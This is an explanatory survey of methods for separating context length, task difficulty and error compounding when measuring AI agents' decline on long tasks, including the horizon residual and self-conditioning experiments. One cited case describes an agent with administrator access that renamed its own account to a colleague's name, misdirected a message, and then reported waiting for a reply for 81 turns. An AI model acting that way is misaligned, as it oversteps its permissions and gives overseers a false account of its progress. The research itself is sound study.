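# Separating context length from task difficulty when measuring how AI agents degrade

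## What changes when an agent's run gets longer

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop": the model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Some agents fix bugs in code, while others search the web or operate desktop programs. They succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, and researchers disagree about why. A long task offers more chances to fail, and some of its parts may be harder. It also gives the model more text to read, much of it about the agent's own earlier mistakes. The explanation matters because the remedies differ. For example, deleting old text doesn't help an agent that can't do the hard part of the task.

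### One run on a coding task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. In one of them, django-15863, a function that formats numbers loses precision on decimals, and the fix takes one line. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compare two runs on this bug in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Both runs used SWE-agent, a framework that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and submitted a correct fix in 37 steps. With GPT-4, the agent found the right file, edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed after 36 steps.

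A step is one turn of the loop, usually one model call and one action. A stage is a larger part of the task whose completion someone can check separately, such as reproducing the bug. A one-line fix has few stages, while moving a large program to a new database might have dozens. If every stage has to succeed, the chance of finishing falls as the number of stages rises, even when no stage is harder than the one before. The next section explains this effect, called error compounding. Stages also differ in local difficulty, which is how often a given agent fails a stage when it starts from a clean, correct position. GPT-4, for example, found the file but failed at the edit. Later stages of a long job may be harder than early ones.

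The context is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. Its length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start it holds the instructions, the bug report and descriptions of the tools. After that the transcript takes over, the part of the context that records the agent's own actions, reasoning and tool outputs. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the growth as

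Cₜ = C₀ + Σ (oⱼ + rⱼ), summed over every turn j before turn t,

where Cₜ is the context at turn t, C₀ the starting context, oⱼ the text the model wrote at turn j and rⱼ the tool output that came back. Nothing ever leaves the sum, so the model reads an early error message again at every later turn.

In 600 released coding runs, split across two models and two frameworks, Kumar and Pandey found a median of 60 to 134 turns and a median tool output of only 118 to 286 tokens. Edit outputs are longer, about 787 tokens on average, because the editing tool echoes the surrounding code. By their averages, 100 turns add roughly 45,000 tokens of tool output, and tool output makes up 66 to 74% of the transcript's growth. The collection leaves out runs that hit their step limit, so the longest ones are missing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem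 for another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, presumably because the total counts the transcript again each time the model re-reads it.

As a run gets longer, the content of the text changes as well as its length. The two django transcripts had almost the same number of steps, but one contained a clean investigation and the other many broken edits. Either the amount of text or its content could affect the next action. Anthropic uses the term context rot for a model's declining ability to recall information as the context grows; here it means any harmful effect on success that appears as the visible text gets longer. Such effects probably exist. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that performance fell as the input got longer while the difficulty stayed constant. Most of those tests were single prompts, though, and none had an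 agent working through a job.

The last thing that grows is the change to the environment state, meaning whatever the agent has altered outside the context, such as files, databases and accounts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a repository's location over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 98 actions, it made two changes outside the context, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Wiping the transcript would have removed the false belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

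### Why a plot of success against step count names no cause

At step 80 of a run, an agent has been through more stages than at step 5 and may have reached harder ones. Its context is longer and probably holds more of its own errors, and it is working on files it has already changed. A plot of success against step count does not separate the effects of these changes.

Run length can also be related to failure for reasons other than degradation. When a bug is hard to understand, the agent explores more, which lengthens the run, and is also more likely to get the fix wrong. Length and failure then rise together without either causing the other, and the bug's difficulty is what statisticians call a confounder. Mistakes can also lengthen a run, because the agent takes extra steps trying to repair them. A careful agent may take more steps because it tests its work, which would associate longer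 runs with success. Finally, a cap on the number of steps turns long runs into failures if they reach the cap unfinished.

Comparing the lengths of failed and successful runs can mislead when the runs come from different tasks. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that failed coding runs were consistently longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5%. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for every agent in a set of 9,374 runs by 19 agents, with failed runs longer by 14% to 112%. The pattern reversed when they compared runs on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

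The second comparison doesn't show that long runs help. On any one task, the agents that succeed tend to be the stronger ones, and the stronger agents in this collection spent a larger share of their steps checking their work. The first comparison is between tasks of varying difficulty for the same agent, while the second is between different agents on the same task. Comparing an agent's own successes and failures on the same task would be better because it would hold both agent and task constant, but each agent had only one run per task.

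Sorting runs by what their transcripts contain gives somewhat better evidence about the effect of length. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that answer hard questions by searching. As runs lengthened, accuracy dropped sharply, and the models increasingly gave up or offered wrong answers that they admitted were uncertain, long before the context was full. The researchers had another model label the steps that showed "struggle" (repeated failure or no progress). Runs with more struggle generally ended in one of these two ways more often than runs of similar length with less struggle, and longer runs did so more often than shorter runs with a similar amount of struggle. This is consistent with both the content and the amount of text doing harm. But sorting the runs this way does not hold the question fixed, and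 harder questions would also produce more struggle, longer runs and more giving up.

### Required and realised length

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "length" for two quantities. Required length is the least number of steps or stages a competent solver would need. Realised length is the number of steps a particular run took, including retries and detours. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, treat required length as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. Realised length also depends on the agent and on luck. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty. A long run can therefore be a result of failure, and it is a mistake to then treat its length as the cause.

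*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes an agent building a simple web scraper. The task did not grow during the run, but the agent often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then either got stuck trying to correct it or introduced a new error that broke the script.

Agents also take unnecessary steps when they succeed. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out by hand the minimal steps for 369 desktop-computer tasks and found that even leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on the components of user interfaces, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks in one setup but only 56.1% within the number of steps a human used. This comparison favors the agent, because one of its steps could include up to four clicks or keystrokes.

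*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the length a task requires as its intrinsic horizon, H*, the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs to complete it. The paper's benchmark, HORIZON, is a set of tasks lengthened in a controlled way. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has H* = 8, counting each step from searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating through to checkout. Under this definition, a simple task is still short even if an agent spends 50 actions failing repeatedly at part of it.

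The definition is sound, but H* is hard to measure because it requires an optimal solution. The benchmark's paper lists expert demonstrations, oracle solvers (programs that already know the answer) and formal specifications as possible sources, but many realistic tasks have none of these. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, could not correct for the ideal number of steps because that number was unknown, so it divides each agent's score by the number of steps the agent took.

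Even when a solution is known, the number of actions it takes depends on what counts as one action. Abhyankar and colleagues had to make two lists for each task, one of single actions and one that groups the actions a person could perform from the same screenshot. The number also depends on what the ideal solver knows. Someone who has already seen the answer can repair django-15863 with one edit, while a competent person who hasn't must first find the file and should run the tests afterwards. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) partly addresses this by defining the minimum as the lowest-cost path that succeeds with at least a stated probability, which leaves room for sensible checking. It measures waste as (actual cost − minimum cost) ÷ minimum cost, so if every operation has the same cost, using eighty operations on a twenty-operation task gives a score of 3. The researchers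 could calculate the minimum only because they had built the environment themselves.

HORIZON plots success against an extension level, s, rather than against H*. The extension level is roughly the number of subtasks combined into one task. Raising s by one adds one or two permission checks in the operating-system tasks and two or three filtering operations in the database tasks. H* rises with s, but at a different rate in each domain, so if success collapsed at s = 3 in web tasks and at s = 6 in database tasks, that would not show that web agents fail on shorter tasks.

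### Hazard and survival

Medical statistics has terms for risk over time that also apply to agents. One is the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed earlier. If 10 of 100 runs of one task fail at step one, and nine of the remaining 90 fail at step two, the hazard is 10% at both steps. Fewer runs failed at step two only because fewer were left to fail.

The survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet failed, here 90% after step one and 81% after step two. Each value is the previous one multiplied by one minus the hazard. If the hazard stays at 10%, survival falls to about 73% after step three and 35% after step ten, even though the agent is as reliable at the tenth step as at the first. A falling survival curve is therefore not evidence that an agent gets worse during a run. A rising hazard would be better evidence, though harder late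 steps would also raise it.

The two are easy to mix up. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on synthetic tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal reads this as a rising hazard. But the paper also finds that agents rarely recover from an error, and the late average appears to include runs that had gone wrong much earlier. In the example above, if failed runs stay wrong, the share of correct steps falls from 90% to 81% to 73% even though the hazard stays constant. The same effect could explain some or all of the drop Mittal measured.

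Estimating a hazard also requires timing each failure, which is difficult with agents. A syntax error that the agent corrects two steps later is hardly a failure of the run, and other errors stay hidden at first. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model trace 95 failed runs back to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. Timing failures by their symptoms will therefore make risk appear to build late in runs that went wrong near the start.

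### What a measurer might want to know

How much the causes of failure need to be separated depends on the question. A company deciding whether to give its bug reports to an agent wants to know whether the agent will succeed in use. Failures from every cause count, including detours and the agent's own earlier mistakes, so the company can test the agent on whole runs of realistic tasks. Time-horizon curves, which relate success to how long a task takes a human, mostly measure this kind of overall performance.

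Testing whether a longer history harms an agent requires giving the same agent the same remaining work, once after a short history and once after a long one. A drop in success on longer tasks is not enough to show that the history is the cause, because the remaining work differs too.

If an agent's history does harm its performance, an engineer will want to know whether the transcript or the changed state of the system is responsible, since clearing a transcript is easy and undoing changes to a live system may be impossible. To find out, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix a chain of bugs, includes a mode that carries the conversation from one bug to the next, which adds 10,000 to 16,000 tokens to the peak context. The cause may also be neither the transcript nor the system's state. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' 95 failed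 runs, the annotating model judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again.

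## Predicting long-task success from short stages

Success rates could fall on longer tasks just because errors compound. To tell whether an agent also gets worse as it works, researchers need to know how large a drop compounding alone would cause. They usually measure how often the agent passes each stage on its own, multiply those rates to predict its success rate on the whole task, and compare the prediction with its actual rate when it works from start to finish.

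### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that all n steps of a task have to go right, that the agent gets each one right with probability p, and that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. Then

P(all n steps right) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps without an error and a 61% chance of getting through 50. At 69 steps the chance falls below one half. If the accuracy per step is p, the chance of success first falls below s after log(s) ÷ log(p) steps, rounded up. With 99.9% accuracy, it falls below one half at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times as long.

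Real stages differ in difficulty, so the more useful version multiplies unequal rates:

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qᵢ is the chance of passing stage i when the agent has passed all the earlier ones. Rates of 90% and 80% predict 72% for a two-stage task. Each qᵢ is one minus the hazard at that stage, and the product is the last point on the survival curve.

Multiplying the stages' pass rates can underestimate long-task success, and so hide real degradation, if those rates include runs that failed an earlier stage. If 80 of 100 runs pass stage one, and 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 pass stage two, then stage two's overall pass rate is 80%. Multiplying 80% by 80% predicts that 64 runs pass both stages, when 72 did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found this error in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models tested, at every length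 beyond a few steps, multiplying the overall rates underestimated the chance that a run was still on track.

### The horizon residual

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) used an early form of this comparison on pairs of school maths questions, where the answer to the first question was a number in the second. It subtracted the product of the two separate scores from the score on the pairs. Cheaper models that matched expensive ones on the original questions did much worse on the pairs.

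Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, turned the comparison into a procedure for agents. The researcher divides a task into stages that each have a test for completion, and fixes a starting position, or checkpoint, for each stage in advance. The same agent, with the same model, prompt and tools, attempts each stage from its checkpoint, and the product of its success rates gives P_expected. The agent then attempts the whole task without a break, which gives P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

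Γ = ln(P_expected ÷ P_observed).

A residual of zero means the prediction was right. It is positive when the agent does worse than predicted and negative when it does better.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has four bugs to repair and fixes each one 80% of the time from a clean checkpoint. The predicted chance of fixing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completed 41% of full runs, compounding would explain the whole drop from 80%. If it completed only 10%, the residual would be ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41, meaning the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

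The logarithm makes it possible to split the residual into stages. If rᵢ is the chance of passing stage i during a full run, again given success so far, then P_observed is the product of the rᵢ and

Γ = Σ ln(qᵢ ÷ rᵢ).

Peng and colleagues suppose that the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Working backwards gives these success rates:

| Repair | Success from a checkpoint (qᵢ) | Success in a full run (rᵢ) | Contribution to Γ | Runs still on track, of 100 |
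|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 65 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 10 |

The third repair has the largest shortfall, but the cause may lie in an earlier repair. For example, an edit made during the first repair could break a file that the agent doesn't need until the third. The later rates are also less certain, since only 14 runs in 100 reach the fourth repair.

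A robotics experiment shows how a fault in one stage can appear in the next. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot had to grasp, insert and rotate parts in a wrench-and-screw assembly. When each stage began from a position left by an expert program, the robot passed the three stages 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2% of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts 90% success on the whole task, but the robot managed 54.5%, a residual of 0.50. It completed grasping and insertion in sequence only 55.5% of the time, so most of the loss appeared at insertion, when the robot had done the grasping itself.

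The researchers also trained a version with an extra reward from a "foresight" predictor. Its insertion rate from the expert's position was no better, at 91.4%, but it completed 85.6% of full tasks, close to the 87% expected from its own stage success rates. Presumably, the ordinary robot's grasps passed the grasp test but left the part in a position that made insertion hard.

### How many runs the comparison needs

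Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of an estimated residual:

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ) ÷ (mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed) ÷ (m₀P_observed),

where mᵢ is the number of attempts at stage i and m₀ the number of full runs. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 full runs, the stages contribute 0.02 to the variance and the full runs 0.18. The 95% interval around 1.41 then runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the true prediction could be anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times the true success rate. Using 200 full runs would narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 1.9. More attempts at the separate repairs would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the rare successes in full runs.

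If no full run succeeds, the estimated residual is infinite. If predicted success is close to zero, repeated failures are expected and provide little evidence of degradation. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend tasks with predicted success well away from both 0% and 100%.

The formula also assumes that the estimates are independent, which they rarely are when they come from the same tasks. Peng and colleagues say that this makes the formula understate the uncertainty. Positive correlation among the stage estimates does have that effect, but positive correlation between the predicted and observed rates makes the formula overstate the uncertainty, because shared errors partly cancel in the ratio. Their recommended method accounts for both by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the data, with all their runs, and recalculating the residual each time to measure how much it varies.

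### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Averaging stage success rates over easy and hard tasks can badly underestimate success on long tasks. Suppose an agent passes every stage on half of a benchmark's tasks and 60% of stages on the other half. Its average stage success rate is 80%, so its predicted success rate on four-stage tasks is 0.8⁴, or 41%. But it completes all the easy tasks and 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the hard ones, so its actual success rate is 56%.

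Now suppose a long history does harm this agent, lowering its success from 56% to 41%. The observed rate matches the prediction from the average stage rate, so the residual is zero and the comparison misses a loss of 15 percentage points. Multiplying the stage rates within each task before averaging over tasks corrects this error, which arises because stages in the same task share its difficulty. If the stages were shuffled at random among tasks, the two calculations would agree on average.

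*Beyond pass@1* (2026) predicts success on long tasks from the average success rate on short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the predicted rate for tasks about four times as long is 0.758⁴, or 33%. The observed rate was 22.2%. Variation between tasks probably doesn't explain this shortfall, since it would usually make the prediction too low. The long tasks may have contained harder stages, which the prediction would miss because it doesn't use success rates from those stages. The paper suggests that agents persist in an error once they have made it, but if every stage must succeed, what an agent does after its first failed stage cannot lower the success rate further.

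### Recovery from errors

The pⁿ formula treats every error as final, but agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step it moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
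| Clean | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Contaminated | r | 95% − r | 5% |
| Failed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Here r is the recovery rate. If Cₜ is the share of clean runs after step t and Xₜ the share of contaminated ones, then

Cₜ₊₁ = 0.97Cₜ + rXₜ

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.03Cₜ + (0.95 − r)Xₜ.

All runs start clean, so after one step 97% are clean and 3% are contaminated. With a recovery rate of 25%, after the second step 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and about 0.2% have failed.

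After 100 steps without recovery, about 5% of runs are clean and another 6% are contaminated but still running. With a recovery rate of 25%, about 58% are clean. Raising 0.97 to the 100th power gives a prediction of 5% in both cases. The recovering agent does better because a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step, so only one error in six is eventually fatal.

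Recovery can therefore hide degradation. If a long history doubled the error rate in this model to 6% per step, the share of clean runs after 100 steps would fall from 58% to 36%. That is still far above the 5% prediction, so a researcher who relied on this comparison would conclude that the agent was doing better than expected.

The probabilities in the model are invented, and real recovery rates are hard to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but never fully removed the error. Because the sample includes only failures, it leaves out the runs that recovered. The same paper cites figures for SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. The rate may be lower because an error makes recovery harder, or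 because the edits that failed once were harder to begin with.

Measuring whole stages removes part of the problem, since a mistake that the agent repairs before the end of the stage doesn't count against it, though one that it repairs later still does. For tasks with retries or several possible routes, Peng and colleagues recommend replacing the product of stage success rates with a simulation that uses measured probabilities of moving from one state to another.

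### Stages that a full run can skip

The product is also too low if it includes stages that the whole task doesn't require. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve sending requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading. The models attempted the jobs singly and in chains of up to 20. For 20-job chains, the success rate predicted from single jobs was 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%, a residual of −0.59. For two-job chains, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

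Wan and colleagues conclude that failures aren't independent, and offer two explanations. One is that a model that can handle the early jobs in a simulated service tends to handle the later ones too. The other is that the grading checks the final answer and state, but checks earlier results only if later work depends on them. The median successful run on a 20-job chain made 14 tool calls, so many runs apparently skipped some of the jobs, whereas the prediction included the risk of failing each of the 20.

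The choice of data also favors the models. The 74.4% comes from nine simulated services and leaves out two in which no model passed the 20-job chain. Including those two lowers the rate to 60.9%. Wan and colleagues had some reason to exclude them, because the grader checked steps that the instructions didn't mention, but excluding services on which every model failed was bound to raise the observed rate. The negative residual is good evidence against multiplying these particular rates, but much weaker evidence that agents benefit from a long run.

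### What a checkpoint gives the agent

Starting an agent partway through a task can make the remaining work easier for reasons other than a shorter history. An agent told to "update the API" doesn't have to work out how to divide the task or what comes next, as it would in a full run. The files at the checkpoint may also contain a correct solution to the earlier stages. Both advantages raise the predicted success rate and produce a positive residual even if the agent never degrades. Peng and colleagues suggest testing each stage with and without its stated goal.

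Checkpoints can also give an agent a larger step budget. An agent with 50 steps for each of four stages has 200 steps, and comparing it with a full run capped at 100 would mix the effects of length and the cap. *R-Horizon* (2025), which is unrelated to the HORIZON benchmark, may have this problem. It chains maths problems by making a number in each one depend on the previous answer. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem needs the number 30, the text tells the model to add 18 to its first answer. A model that solved the first problem then faces essentially the original second one.

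DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from a 2025 mathematics competition but only 24.6% of chains of five. If it had solved each problem in a chain at the single-problem rate, it would have completed about 51% of the chains. The output limit was 64,000 tokens, apparently for single problems and chains alike, so five problems had to share the space that one could use alone. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. The experiment doesn't show how the models would have done on chains with five times the space.

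Whether the residual includes harm from a long transcript depends on the text supplied at the checkpoint. If the agent starts each stage with an empty transcript, any such harm occurs only in the full run and makes the residual positive. If it starts with a transcript as long as the one it would have had by that point in the full run, the harm also lowers the predicted rate and cancels out. The second version is useful for forecasting performance in use, but it cannot show whether a long transcript is harmful.

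Finally, a checkpoint may be incompatible with the agent's work in the previous stage. An agent might acceptably complete the first stage by storing dates as text, while the checkpoint that starts the next stage stores them as numbers. Multiplying the two stages' success rates then combines results that could not occur in the same run. Because the choice of stages and checkpoints can change even the residual's sign, Peng and colleagues advise calculating the residual under several reasonable choices and drawing a conclusion only if the sign stays the same.

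### SWE-Milestone: two scores without a prediction

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' performance on separate stages with their performance in continuous work on real software. The benchmark, also called *EvoClaw*, divides the development of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones with 109 dependencies. In the independent test, the agent starts each milestone from a correct version of the code. In the continuous test, it builds on its own earlier work, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on.

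The score for a milestone combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" counts those tests and "broken" counts tests that used to pass and no longer do. The score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

averaged over the milestones in each project and then over projects. Independent scores were above 80%. The best continuous score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously.

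Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulating errors rather than to the difficulty of the milestones. The independent scores show that agents can do most of the work from a correct start. But nobody has combined these scores into a prediction that accounts for the dependencies between milestones, so we can't yet tell from them how much of the gap is ordinary compounding.

A rough calculation shows how much dependencies between milestones could matter. It assumes that an agent that never degrades has an 80% chance of passing a milestone, and that each project has 14 milestones, the average here. If no milestone depends on another, the agent should average 80% in the continuous test. If the milestones form a strict chain in which one failure ruins everything after it, the agent passes the first 80% of the time, the second 64%, and so on, for an average of only 27%. The best observed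 score, 38%, lies between the two. The actual projects are neither strict chains nor fully independent, so without a calculation for their real structure, 38% could be better or worse than compounding failures alone would produce.

Even that calculation would need different data, since a score of 80% is partial credit and not an 80% chance of success. In the continuous test the highest share of milestones that any agent fully completed was 13.37%. The benchmark's construction also affects the independent scores. Annotators ran a strong coding agent on each milestone separately, looked at which tests it failed, and added missing details to the instructions until leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. They checked the continuous version for missing information too, but the high independent scores are partly a product of this process. (*ChainSWE*, which compares inherited code with correct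 code one bug at a time, doesn't combine its rates into a prediction either.)

The benchmark offers better evidence about how the agents fail. As the continuous runs went on, the agents kept making new tests pass at a nearly steady rate, while precision leveled off as broken tests accumulated. This suggests damage to the code more than a declining ability to write it. The long history also seems to have helped at one point in the first half of a project, when agents needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones done separately, probably because they already knew the code. However, the experiment changed the code and the transcript together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

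### Varying depth and difficulty separately

Peng and colleagues propose recording two numbers for every task so that dependencies aren't confused with the amount of work. Work exposure is the number of stages the task requires. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain in which each stage needs the one before. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables has an exposure of 100 and a depth of 1. If changing a database's structure then requires changes to its storage code, its API and the program that uses it, the task's exposure and depth are both 4.

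Their proposed experiment varies depth and local difficulty independently:

| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Separate repairs with tests that locate the fault | Separate repairs with ambiguous failures or security constraints |
| Deep | A migration with explicit steps and strong checks along the way | A migration across several modules with little feedback and difficult recovery |

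Comparing the rows tests the effect of depth. If the shallow and deep tasks have the same number of stages and the same success rates from checkpoints, multiplying those rates gives the same prediction for both. With four stages and a 90% success rate on each, the prediction is 66%. A shortfall only in the deep tasks would suggest that the agent is less likely to succeed when it relies on its own earlier work. Transcript length would be an unlikely explanation if the shallow runs were just as long. Comparing the columns tests whether the prediction still holds when stages get harder. At 80% per stage it drops to 41%, and the harder stages would be enough to explain an observed fall to about that level.

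The stage success rates have to be measured on the agent under test, because difficulty depends on the agent's tools and feedback as well as the work. The same code change can be much easier when a failing test identifies the faulty line than when the only test comes at the end. Peng and colleagues haven't run this experiment. Matching the rows may be the hardest part, because stages deep in a migration often provide less feedback than separate repairs, and the resulting difference in local difficulty would look like an effect of depth.

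## Adding steps without making each step harder

When an agent falls short of the stage-by-stage prediction, the result is hard to interpret, partly because real stages differ in difficulty. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by inventing a task in which every step is the same small operation, a program can check each answer, and a longer version only adds steps. If accuracy per step falls as the run goes on, harder steps can't be the reason.

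In a running total, one mistake makes every later answer wrong. Counting all of those answers as errors would make average accuracy fall even if the chance of a new mistake at each step stays constant, as may have happened in Mittal's data. The alternative is to check whether each answer follows correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong.

### A running total with nothing to plan

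Sinha, Arun and colleagues scored steps this way in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025, later revised). They gave a model a dictionary that paired each of 100 five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

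The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, and the gap between small and large models widened.

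The steps are not quite identical. The total starts at zero, so the first turn needs a lookup but no real addition, and by turn 100 the total is typically in the hundreds. This may explain some of the early fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above accuracy on the full task. Most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping a running total while also looking up numbers.

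Hidden changes in difficulty can be larger than this. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record, the model wrote a counter, copied a code and added two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The risk of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But the model had more codes to remember by then, and duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only appear late. For duplicates of records 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. The counter, which is the same operation at every step, had no errors in 8,000 steps.

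### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on the running total could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history has the same number of replies, so any difference in accuracy between a history with many errors and one with none comes from the content. When the history has no errors, earlier mistakes can't explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100. The researchers attribute that drop to the longer context, although the larger totals may contribute too.

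Sinha and colleagues found both effects. With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger size largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors rose.

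Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It is also a reason for caution about the experiment, because a model that sees dozens of wrong answers pass without comment may treat them as examples of acceptable replies. A model that rarely makes mistakes would be unlikely to see such a history in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that errors in the history harm performance, but not how much of the decline in ordinary runs they cause.

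Self-conditioning also starts only after the first error, so it cannot explain why so many runs fail in the first place. Qwen3-32B's first mistakes, which often came within 15 turns, must have had another cause. Self-conditioning matters more when an agent gets partial credit or could still repair its first error.

An error can also carry forward without making later steps less accurate. In another experiment, Serval raised the counter in the model's earlier reply by 10 and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. Each new value was correct given the previous one, so scoring each update separately would find no further mistakes. Self-conditioning would have caused new errors in the updates.

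### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the setup removed it from the history after each turn. At turn 100, the models were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it sees. The models may also work out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably they recalculated the total from the list of words. If so, they avoided the errors in the history by redoing the work. An agent often can't do that, because once it has edited a file or sent a message, it has to continue from the result.

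Asking the Gemma3 models, which are not thinking models, to reason step by step did not remove their self-conditioning. That test is less clean because the models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so the researchers had to generate faulty reasoning to go with the faulty answers. The researchers also told models to recheck the previous total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled the context and they then failed more sharply. It made little difference to the thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

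Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3 12B, and shorter histories helped more. The running-total task suits this method unusually well, because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word. Cutting the history also removes both text and errors, so the improvement doesn't show which of them was hurting performance.

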